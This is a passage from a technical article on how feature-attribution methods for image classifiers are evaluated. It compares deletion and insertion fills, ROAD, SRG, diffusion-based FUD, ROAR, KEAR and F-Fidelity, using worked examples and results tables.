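A lower deletion score is better, so the two rankings swap places. Ranking by weight times value now does slightly worse than a random order, which averages 5.

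The test now measures the effect of b being 4 instead of the mean, 3.5, which is much smaller than the effect of b being 4 instead of 0, as measured with the zero fill. In a linear model, removing a feature lowers the output by weight × (value − fill), so the drops are now 3 for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for c. Ranking features by weight alone scores best only because it happens to match the order of these drops. Integrated Gradients would return exactly 3, 0.5 and 1 if it started from the same averages, so a method that shares its reference values with the test has a built-in advantage.

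### Which ranking is optimal for which fill

Picard and colleagues try to prove this dependence for linear models in general. They show that ranking features by weight times value gives the lowest possible deletion score when removed features are set to zero. Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce that ranking on a linear model.

Picard and colleagues also consider an evaluator that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. They conclude that ranking features by weight alone is then optimal, which would favour the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

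This second result has the wrong sign. The added noise averages +½, so perturbing a feature with a positive weight raises the average output. The deletion score is therefore lowest when the evaluator perturbs the features with the smallest weights first. In the example, ranking by weight gives average outputs of 9.5, 10.5 and 11, while the reverse order gives 8.5, 9.5 and 11. The plain gradient, which ranks by weight, gets the worst possible score. If the noise averaged zero, every order would get the same score, because the average output would never change.

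The broader conclusion still holds because the two fills favor different rankings. But the noise result can't explain the paper's experiments, in which the "uniform" fill replaces pixels with random values between 0 and 1. On a linear model, this fill has the same average effect as a constant fill of 0.5.

### The trade-off between the two demands

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills. Five fills were constant colours, two were random noise, two shuffled the removed pixels, and two scrambled the image's frequency components. The ranking of attribution methods changed so much from fill to fill that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the fill that suited it.

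Insertion rankings were much more stable on this network because insertion starts from an out-of-distribution image. On a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, insertion rankings depended more on the fill, and deletion was as unreliable as before.

Picard and colleagues compared the 11 fills by measuring how much each one lowered the network's logits, as a measure of information removed, and how far it moved the image from the nearest training example, as a measure of distribution shift. The fills that removed more information also caused more shift. The table lists the usual choices, including two kinds of inpainting and blur, which kept the outline of objects recognisable in Jain and colleagues' tests.

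| Fill | Removing the information | Staying in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (often black) | Good, unless black is itself evidence for a class | Poor: flat patches with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | Good, except where the original was already near the mean | Poor, for the same reason |
| Blur | Weak: rough shapes and colours remain | Better: the edges are softer |
| Random noise | Good | Poor: photographs rarely have this texture |
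| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | Partial: nearby colours spread into the gap | Good for small gaps, worse for large ones |
| Diffusion inpainting | Uncertain: the generator may redraw the same content | Usually the best |

Picard and colleagues argue that the fill should depend on the model, because networks differ in what counts as empty. They construct an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero. That layer outputs only its built-in constants, so the image supplies no evidence for any class. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each frequency at its dataset average and adjust only its phase, which determines where the patterns fall. The resulting images looked very different across nine ImageNet models.

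This fill had a better trade-off than the other 11. Part of that result follows from the procedure, which minimises the activity that feeds the logits, because the logits are also used to measure how much information was removed. The distance measure has a similar weakness, because an image with all-zero activations can be close to a training image with small activations without resembling any photograph. Pasting parts of the constructed image into a real one still creates edges. The paper doesn't test whether evaluations that use the new fill rank attribution methods correctly.

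### Mask shapes and interpolated pixels

A constant fill causes another problem when the evaluator retrains the network on altered images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate it with a task where a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object, so the filled patch is on the same side as the object. A network retrained on these images can get the answer from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

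They formalise this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask itself. The third is the class information that the mask adds once the filled image is known. When a constant fill makes the mask plainly visible, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

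The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone, using masks from several attribution methods. With masks from a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the mask harder to see. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

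missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the exact linear pattern. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors with the constant fill and many more with this one.

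The mask-leak argument applies to retraining. A network that has never trained on masked images can't have learned which masks go with which classes, although a mask's shape can still resemble an object, as with the balloon on Petsiuk and colleagues' canvas. But the smoother fill also helps without retraining, because it causes less shift. In an appendix, Rong and colleagues report results for removing the half of the pixels that the noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest. With the mean fill, the original network's accuracy was 15% and a retrained network's was 75%. Much of this 60-point gap was due to shift, though some of the retrained network's accuracy may come from using the mask to identify the class. Noisy linear imputation reduced the gap to 22 points (46% against 68%), but with 90% of the pixels removed, its gap was 36 points.

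Rong and colleagues call their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It uses the interpolated fill and skips retraining. On CIFAR-10, its ranking of eight attribution methods closely matched the ranking with retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. With the mean fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for the standard test with retraining and a constant fill.

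The other main result concerns the order of removal. An evaluator can remove the most relevant pixels first and look for a fast drop, or remove the least relevant first and look for a slow one. If both versions measure faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods similarly. The table gives the rank correlation between the two versions for three fills. The third fill comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce pixels that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

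| Dataset and test | Mean fill | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, no retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The consistency that made ROAD attractive on CIFAR-10 did not appear on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes. Without retraining, agreement fell from 0.32 with the mean fill to −0.03 with ROAD's own fill. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 are often so close that small differences change the methods' ranking. This plausibly explains the noise, but it also means the test couldn't separate the methods well on this dataset.

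The GAN column shows the risk of judging fills by realism. The GAN's pixels were the hardest to detect, and with half the pixels removed, the gap between the original and retrained networks was only 4 points. But without retraining, the two removal orders gave conflicting results on both datasets. The GAN also added patterns to a dog's coat that weren't in the photograph.

ROAD doesn't remove all sensitivity to mask shape either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed attribution maps with filters that don't use the model. In most comparisons, accuracy in the ROAD test then fell further, which counts as an improvement, even though the filters added no information about the network. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because its interpolation relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. Researchers still use both approaches side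 by side. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) evaluates attributions with a channel-mean fill and also with ROAD in both removal orders.

### Combining the two removal orders

If the two orders disagree, an evaluator could combine them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

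SRG = (average output, least important removed first) − (average output, most important removed first)

This score equals the insertion score minus the deletion score when both directions use the same fill and the same steps. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

The two scores are combined because the fill determines how far each can move from the average for a random ranking. Suppose removing features in random order leaves an average output of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking can lower the most-important-first average by at most 0.2 but raise the least-important-first average by up to 0.8. With a fill that lowers the output less, giving a random average of 0.8, these limits are reversed. They always add up to 1, so the combined score has the same maximum for every fill.

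Blücher and colleagues ranked six attribution methods and a random baseline in 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet images, varying the fill, the number of image patches and the training of the ResNet-50. The fills were the mean colour, patches from other photographs, a single colour taken from the same image, a classical inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. SRG reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

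However, SRG doesn't remove the flip in the linear example. With both averages taken over the outputs after each removal, weight times value scores 2.00 and weight alone scores −0.67 under the zero fill. Under the mean fill, they score −0.33 and 1.67, so the winner still changes. On a linear model, insertion and deletion always favour the same ranking for a given fill, so the difference between them favours that ranking too.

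Picard and colleagues also found instability on a real network, a ResNet-50. They used 14,000 explanations to compute SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 fills, and its rankings were as unstable as those of insertion and deletion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more consistency because their fills removed too little information. The number of methods may also contribute, since 12 methods can be ranked in many more ways than six can. SRG helps correct for the room that a fill leaves, but it does not replace testing several fills.

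Blücher and colleagues also use the average output under random removal to measure a fill's reliability. The diffusion fill scored highest. Patches from other photographs scored low because they did not match the rest of the image, even though every pixel in them was natural. However, the measure does not test whether a fill actually removes the feature, since a fill that put the original pixels back would score best.

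Their experiments also show how much a method gains by sharing its fill with the test. They computed Shapley values with several fills and evaluated them with classical inpainting. Shapley values that used the same inpainting scored 0.47 on SRG, and those that used the mean colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the best attribution method that worked without removing features, scored 0.35, so the shared fill explains only part of the lead that Shapley values with inpainting had over it.

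### Generative fills

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They can also fill in missing parts of an image, which makes them natural candidates for replacing removed regions. *IBO* (2024) uses one to replace regions of tissue microscopy images, where a black square would be unlike anything in the training data.

Picard and colleagues object that filling the gap with a diffusion model may restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The explanation correctly ranks the snow first, and the evaluator removes part of it. The diffusion model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's output hardly changes, so a correct explanation gets a poor score. Removing the dog may even add snow where it stood. In another example, two very different masks led to reconstructions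 with the same content and therefore to the same deletion score.

As with the two versions of SHAP, whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. If the surrounding snow makes the missing snow predictable, removing that patch loses little information, so the small drop is correct for a test meant to be true to the data but misleading for one meant to find which pixels this model uses.

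The choice of inpainting model also matters. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four models on images for a seal detector. Two often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and a third was inconsistent. The researchers chose the fourth, Stable Diffusion, by looking at the results, which doesn't show how natural the fills were to the detector. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) used a better safeguard. It removed objects from scenes to see how descriptions changed, then regenerated all 1,306 edited scenes with a very different inpainting model. The main gap between human and VLM descriptions remained, so artifacts of the first inpainting model alone could not have produced it.

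A diffusion fill is unsuitable for some models. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) study a detector of AI-generated product photographs. It flagged 142 of 368 photographs in which AI tools had changed only one region. Filling a region with a diffusion model could therefore add the evidence that the detector responds to. They describe replacing the region with pixels from a matching source photograph instead.

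### FUD: a diffusion fill that avoids the original class

In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to stop a diffusion model from restoring the evidence that was removed. Their test, FUD, removes the least important pixels first and measures confidence at each share of pixels removed. A slower fall in confidence indicates a more faithful explanation.

1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and replace all the others with random noise.
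2. Use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to move the image a small step towards more probable images. The model doesn't know which class the photograph belonged to.
3. Put the original values of the kept pixels back, because the step may have changed them.
4. Repeat. Near the end, also push the image away from the originally predicted class.
5. Run the classifier on the finished image and record its confidence in that class.

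The direction of each late step is

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the change to the pixels that raises a quantity fastest. P(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, and P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the original class y. The first term makes the image more natural. The second, with its minus sign, discourages new evidence for y. If the fill starts to draw a cat's ear in a photograph that the classifier labelled "cat", this term pushes the pixels towards something else.

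Zhu and colleagues turn on the second term only for the last 5% of the steps, because a classifier's gradient means little while the image is mostly noise. This is worth checking when reimplementing FUD, since the printed pseudocode has the term on during the early steps and off at the end. The source of the gradient is also unclear, because the derivation uses the classifier under test but the experimental settings list a separate pretrained classifier.

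The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 11 attribution methods, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They measured how well an energy-based detector distinguished the altered images from ordinary ones. On ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.897 for images from insertion and deletion, 0.712 for ROAD and 0.686 for FUD, where 0.5 is chance. On the transformer, the figures were 0.878, 0.758 and 0.645, respectively. ROAD came close to FUD on ResNet-50 with a fill that needs far less computation. FUD took about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps.

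Zhu and colleagues also measured how steadily confidence fell, using Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of steps on a curve. A value of 1 means that confidence fell at every step, and a value near 0 means that it rose about as often as it fell.

| Attribution method | ResNet-50, insertion/deletion | ResNet-50, FUD | Transformer, insertion/deletion | Transformer, FUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (SM) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
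| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Guided IG | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Boundary-based IG (BIG) | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| EG | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| FIG | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| AGI | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| MFABA | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| AttEXPlore | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ISA | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| LA | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

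FUD's curves are smoother in all 22 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues take this, together with the lower AUROC and higher image quality, as evidence that FUD evaluates explanations more reliably.

### Why smooth curves and natural images are not enough

Smoothness doesn't distinguish between the rankings or the fills in the linear example. Both rankings give a steadily falling output with both fills, so Kendall's τ is 1 in all four cases, even though one ranking did worse than random and which ranking wins depends on the fill. A rise in the curve isn't always an error either, since removing a feature that counts against the predicted class should raise the output.

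Some of FUD's smoothness may also come from its design. As the evaluator removes more pixels, the term against the original class can change more of the image and so lower the confidence further, whichever pixels the explanation ranked highest. Zhu and colleagues' tuning experiment suggests this. They measured how well the classifier's confidence reflected the share of pixels kept, and the measure stayed flat until the term switched on, then rose sharply. They don't report how the attribution methods rank without the term.

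Likeness to the original photograph is an even weaker sign of a good test, because a fill that restored every pixel would get the highest score while removing nothing. FUD's images scored 0.75 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, against 0.27 for insertion and deletion. In one test with Integrated Gradients, FUD regenerated half of the pixels and the similarity was still 0.948. The removed pixels were probably scattered, so the diffusion model could rebuild them from their neighbours. A high output on such an image is weak evidence that the explanation kept the right half.

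The AUROC has the same weakness in a milder form. Energy also rises as information is lost, so a fill that leaves more of the object visible scores better with an energy-based detector. Even with a perfectly natural image, insertion and deletion don't check whether the model reaches its output by the same internal route as on the original, a limitation noted in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025).

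The rankings differ considerably between metrics. ISA ranks first of the 11 methods on insertion, with a score of 0.568, but tenth on FUD. BIG ranks first on FUD but ninth on deletion. Smoother curves don't always have higher FUD scores. FIG's curves are smoother than those of Integrated Gradients, but FIG has the lowest FUD score and Integrated Gradients the third highest. To find out which ranking is right, an evaluator would need a model whose important features are already known.

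## Retraining or fine-tuning the model on perturbed inputs

An evaluator can reduce distribution shift by training the model on perturbed inputs, as well as by choosing a fill that brings those inputs closer to the original training data. Once a classifier has been trained on enough photographs with grey patches, a grey patch is no longer unusual, and a drop in the output is more likely to reflect lost information. However, this training changes the model, while the explanation under test describes the original model.

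### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain". To test one attribution method, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Train a model and compute attributions for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make four more copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
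3. Train new models from scratch on each copy, five times from different random starts.
4. Measure the new models' accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A larger loss of accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 47,386 training images. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal, then repeated the procedure keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

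The table gives the new models' accuracy, in per cent, for some of the rankings. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 reached 76.68% on ImageNet and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
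| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

When the evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels, lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better ranking. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than both random removal and an edge filter that doesn't use the model. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat random removal.

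Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others scattered the removed pixels more widely. Removing whole objects may have helped the two methods for the wrong reason, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found a bias towards smoothed maps in ROAD, and the same bias appears in ROAR on three datasets.

### A faithful explanation that does worse than random

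ROAR can also give an explanation a lower score because it is correct. Suppose a dataset has three features, a, b and c. Features a and b both equal the correct label, which is +1 or −1, while c is +1 or −1 at random, like a coin toss. The model predicts the sign of a + 0.1c, so it is always right and never uses b. Ranked by the size of their influence, the features are a, then c, then b.

| Order of removal | Retrained, one feature removed | Retrained, two removed | Original model, one removed | Original model, two removed |
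|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b (faithful) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| b, a, c | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Average over all orders | 100% | 83% | 83% | 67% |

When the evaluator removes a, the retrained model learns to use b, and its accuracy stays at 100%. Removing c doesn't change the accuracy either. The faithful ranking therefore scores worse than a random one, and worse than a ranking that starts with b, which the original model ignores. Without retraining, replacing the first feature in the faithful ranking with zero halves the accuracy.

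To deal with redundant features, Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. In this example, the drop comes once both a and b are gone, so the evaluator can tell that the data contain a duplicate but not which copy the model used. They also warn against using ROAR for models that ignore some of their inputs, unless the evaluator recomputes the attributions after each retraining. They consider ROAR safe for deep networks because every feature can contribute to the prediction, but a network may still have learned to rely on only one of two duplicates.

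*GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way of explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, concludes that because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, it indicates the key features in the dataset more than those in one particular model. In the terms of the earlier dispute over SHAP, ROAR is closer to being true to the data. It is therefore suitable for deciding which measurements to collect, but not for auditing a model already in use.

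### Information left at the bottom of the ranking

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, ask why ROAR gives such poor marks to methods with a sound theoretical basis. If N is the set of all features, S the removed ones and y the label, ROAR expects a good explanation to leave almost no information:

I(N without S; y) ≈ 0

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. A model may overlook useful features or leave a duplicate feature unused, and the retrained model can then learn from what remains. Cai and colleagues call this residual information and focus on one source of it, which they name the sign issue.

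Suppose a dataset has 100 foxes, 100 cats and 100 dogs. Pointed ears are visible on 40 of the foxes, all of the cats and none of the dogs, so the classifier treats them as evidence for "cat". In a photograph of a cat, the ears rank near the top and the evaluator removes them. In a photograph of a fox, they count against "fox", so they rank near the bottom and stay. Before the removal, 40 of the 140 animals with visible pointed ears were foxes, but afterwards only those 40 foxes still have them. The retrained model can now use pointed ears to identify these foxes with certainty, which was not possible with the original data, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation gets a bad score.

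Cai and colleagues present a theorem that such a shared feature becomes more informative about the class in which it survives, but the theorem is too general as stated because its proof uses an approximation that holds only for small changes. If pointed ears were visible on just one of the 100 foxes, the information they carry about whether an animal is a fox would fall from 0.23 bits to 0.005, because the evaluator would have deleted the useful fact that almost every animal with pointed ears is a cat. The sign issue does occur, but only when the feature is reasonably common in both classes.

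Negative attributions (blue pixels) on the target object are not necessarily a sign of a bad explanation. Because the class probabilities must add up to 1, a feature can raise the logit for "fox" and still lower its probability. Suppose the logits without the feature are 2 for "fox" and 0 for "cat", which gives "fox" a probability of 88%. If the feature adds 1 to "fox" and 2 to "cat", the logits become 3 and 2, and the probability of "fox" falls to 73%. The feature's attribution would be +1 for the logit but −0.15 for the probability. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

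Hooker and colleagues' figures fit this account. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves only the lowest-ranked tenth. With Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, new models reached 68.20% accuracy from the lowest tenth and 70.38% from the highest, both well above the 63.5% from a random tenth, so the informative pixels were at both ends of the ranking. Squaring the attributions moves both ends to the top, and Hooker and colleagues found that this alone lifted the basic methods slightly above random.

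### Keeping features instead of removing them

One remedy is to rank by absolute size, but this leaves duplicates in place. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, a method they call KEAR, for "keep and retrain". High accuracy after retraining then counts in the explanation's favor. The explanation no longer has to find everything useful in the data, as long as the features it ranks highest are useful.

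In the duplicate example, keeping only a gives 100% accuracy and keeping only c gives 50%, so the faithful ranking is no longer at a disadvantage. But keeping only b also gives 100%, so KEAR can't distinguish the feature the model uses from the copy it doesn't use.

Hooker and colleagues had tried the same reversal and dismissed it because the methods' scores were too close together. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions, which made ROAR seem better at separating methods than it is. The scores were also not close on Birdsnap, where accuracy with a tenth of the pixels kept ranged from 37% for random pixels to 65% for a version of SmoothGrad. The two tests disagreed sharply about SmoothGrad-Squared, which was among the best methods on ImageNet when the evaluator removed its top-ranked pixels and no better than random when the evaluator kept them.

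The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports accuracies for three small datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original network reached 99.04%. Integrated Gradients ranked last in ROAR, with 97.02% against 78.62% for random removal, but first in KEAR, with 98.99%. It also ranked first in KEAR on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which both contain photographs in ten classes.

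Keeping features does not fix the mask leak that Rong and colleagues measured. On MNIST, for example, the tenth of the pixels that are kept may trace the outline of the digit.

### Fine-tuning only the last layer

KEAR requires as much computation as ROAR. To reduce it, Cai and colleagues replace retraining with fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the existing model on new data. Their fastest version, KAFT-C, freezes all the hidden layers and adjusts only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. This also keeps the test closer to the original model. If the hidden layers never learned to detect feature b, an explanation that names b should do badly, because the head receives no information about b.

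According to the paper, KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR because it uses 10% of the training images for 10% of the usual number of passes. The exact speed-up depends on how long the original training took. The experiments used ten passes, while the three small networks had originally needed 30, 80 and 300, so KAFT-C processed 30, 80 and 300 times fewer training images, respectively. The evaluator also needs to compute attributions for only a fraction of the training set.

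For the final comparison, Cai and colleagues pair KAFT-C with the opposite test, which removes the pixels with the largest absolute attributions and again fine-tunes only the head. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, computed as the average gap in percentage points over ten levels of removal, from 0% to 90%. A higher score is better. SwinT, in the last column, is a vision transformer.

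| Attribution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | | | | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | | | | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | | | | 30.07 | 30.05 |

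Expected Gradients is Integrated Gradients averaged over many reference inputs, and the smoothed version adds noise along the path from the reference to the input.

Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on SwinT, where its curves nearly matched those for random removal. Cai and colleagues suggest that the output may stay flat along most of the path, so the average slope barely reflects the part where it changes, or that the contributions of interacting features may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the slope is zero at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both features zero attribution, even though setting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. Noise pushes the path off the straight line, which could explain why the smoothed version did well on both networks.

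Cai and colleagues' validation of their tests is weak because it relies on an expected ranking. From theory, they expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. They count the matching results on four of the five networks as evidence for the tests, but attribute the mismatch on SwinT to a failure of Integrated Gradients. They may be right on both counts, since they show images in which Integrated Gradients gave high scores to regions that were uninformative for SwinT. But nobody knows which pixels these networks use, and an evaluator who relies on the expected ranking to validate the tests can't also use the tests to check that ranking.

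That order also depends partly on Integrated Gradients' explicit reference value. The tests fill removed pixels with this same value, which gives the method the kind of built-in advantage seen earlier with the linear model.

### F-Fidelity: random masks and one surrogate

In ROAR and KEAR, every attribution method gets its own retrained models, so part of the difference between two methods' scores may come from the models. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes one copy of the model, the surrogate, on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, and uses it to test every explanation. The random masks don't depend on any explanation or class, so they can't reveal the correct class during training.

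By default, fine-tuning removes up to 10% of the features. The evaluator must then avoid removing more than that in the test, even when an explanation marks a large region. If an explanation marks s features out of n,

number removed = min(0.5 · s, 0.1 · n)

In an image of 1,000 pixels with 400 marked, half of the marked region is 200 pixels, which exceeds the limit of 100, so the evaluator removes 100 marked pixels at random. The evaluator records whether the surrogate still predicts the right class and averages the results over 50 random draws. The first score is the loss of accuracy, where higher is better. The second score is the loss from removing unmarked pixels in the same way, where lower is better.

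Fine-tuning makes the model much more stable. On CIFAR-100, a small ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 56.70% when 5% of the pixels were missing at random, and to 41.81% when 10% were. The fine-tuned surrogate's accuracy stayed at about 73% throughout.

Training still matches the test only partly, however, because Zheng and colleagues match the number of missing pixels but not their arrangement. During fine-tuning, the gaps are spread over the whole image, whereas in the test they all fall inside the marked region. If an explanation marks 5% of the image, the surrogate is tested on an image with half of that small area missing and everything else intact, a pattern that random masks almost never produce.

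### Testing the test with degraded explanations

Zheng and colleagues start from one explanation and replace a growing share of it with random noise, in steps of 20% up to 100%. More noise should make the explanation worse, so they know the correct order of the six versions in advance, without relying on a theoretical expectation about which attribution method is best. They then check whether each metric recovers that order, using explanations that mark between 5% and 95% of the image.

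The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the known order when the evaluator removes the marked pixels. A value of 1 means the metric recovered the order, and −1 means it reversed the order. The paper prints these correlations with the opposite sign. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM produce heat maps from the activity and gradients in a network's convolutional layers. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that also removes a random part of the marked region, but without fine-tuning.

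| Explanation and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the versions in nearly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity did best but was far from perfect on the two heat-map methods, with a correlation of only 0.26 for LayerCAM. In the other three rows, R-Fidelity did just as well, so removing only part of the marked region was enough there and fine-tuning added no measurable benefit.

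When the evaluator kept the marked pixels and removed the others, all four metrics recovered the order perfectly in all five cases. This is better evidence for Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping features than their own comparison with theory. The metrics did less well on sensor data from a boiler, where the correlations in this direction were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

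Plain removal probably reverses the order because of distribution shift. A Grad-CAM map marks a compact region, but noise scatters the marked pixels across the image. Scattered gaps badly damage an ordinary classifier, so the noisier explanation causes a larger drop and looks better. Fine-tuning on scattered gaps removes this kind of damage, so the experiment suits F-Fidelity well. ROAR's reversal is harder to explain, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAR usually favours smoother maps.

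The known order also covers only versions of one explanation, but evaluators usually want to compare different attribution methods. It holds only if the starting explanation is good, because adding noise to a useless one doesn't make it worse.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised model in which features fall into groups of equal importance, the first score rises until the explanation covers the whole of the most important group and eventually falls as the explanation grows further. On coloured digits that filled 10% to 25% of the image, the curve's turning points indicated the size of the digit, although the changes were smoother than predicted.

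On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, testing two attribution methods took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Fine-tuning the surrogate took about as long as one of ROAR's retrainings, so F-Fidelity saves time by fine-tuning only once. Each additional method takes about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and roughly 3,700 with ROAR.

The surrogate is still a different model from the original. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher limit on the random masks made the surrogate more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions. F-Fidelity takes the explanation from the original model but measures the drop on the surrogate, so a low score can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the two models rely on different features.

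### In-domain single deletion

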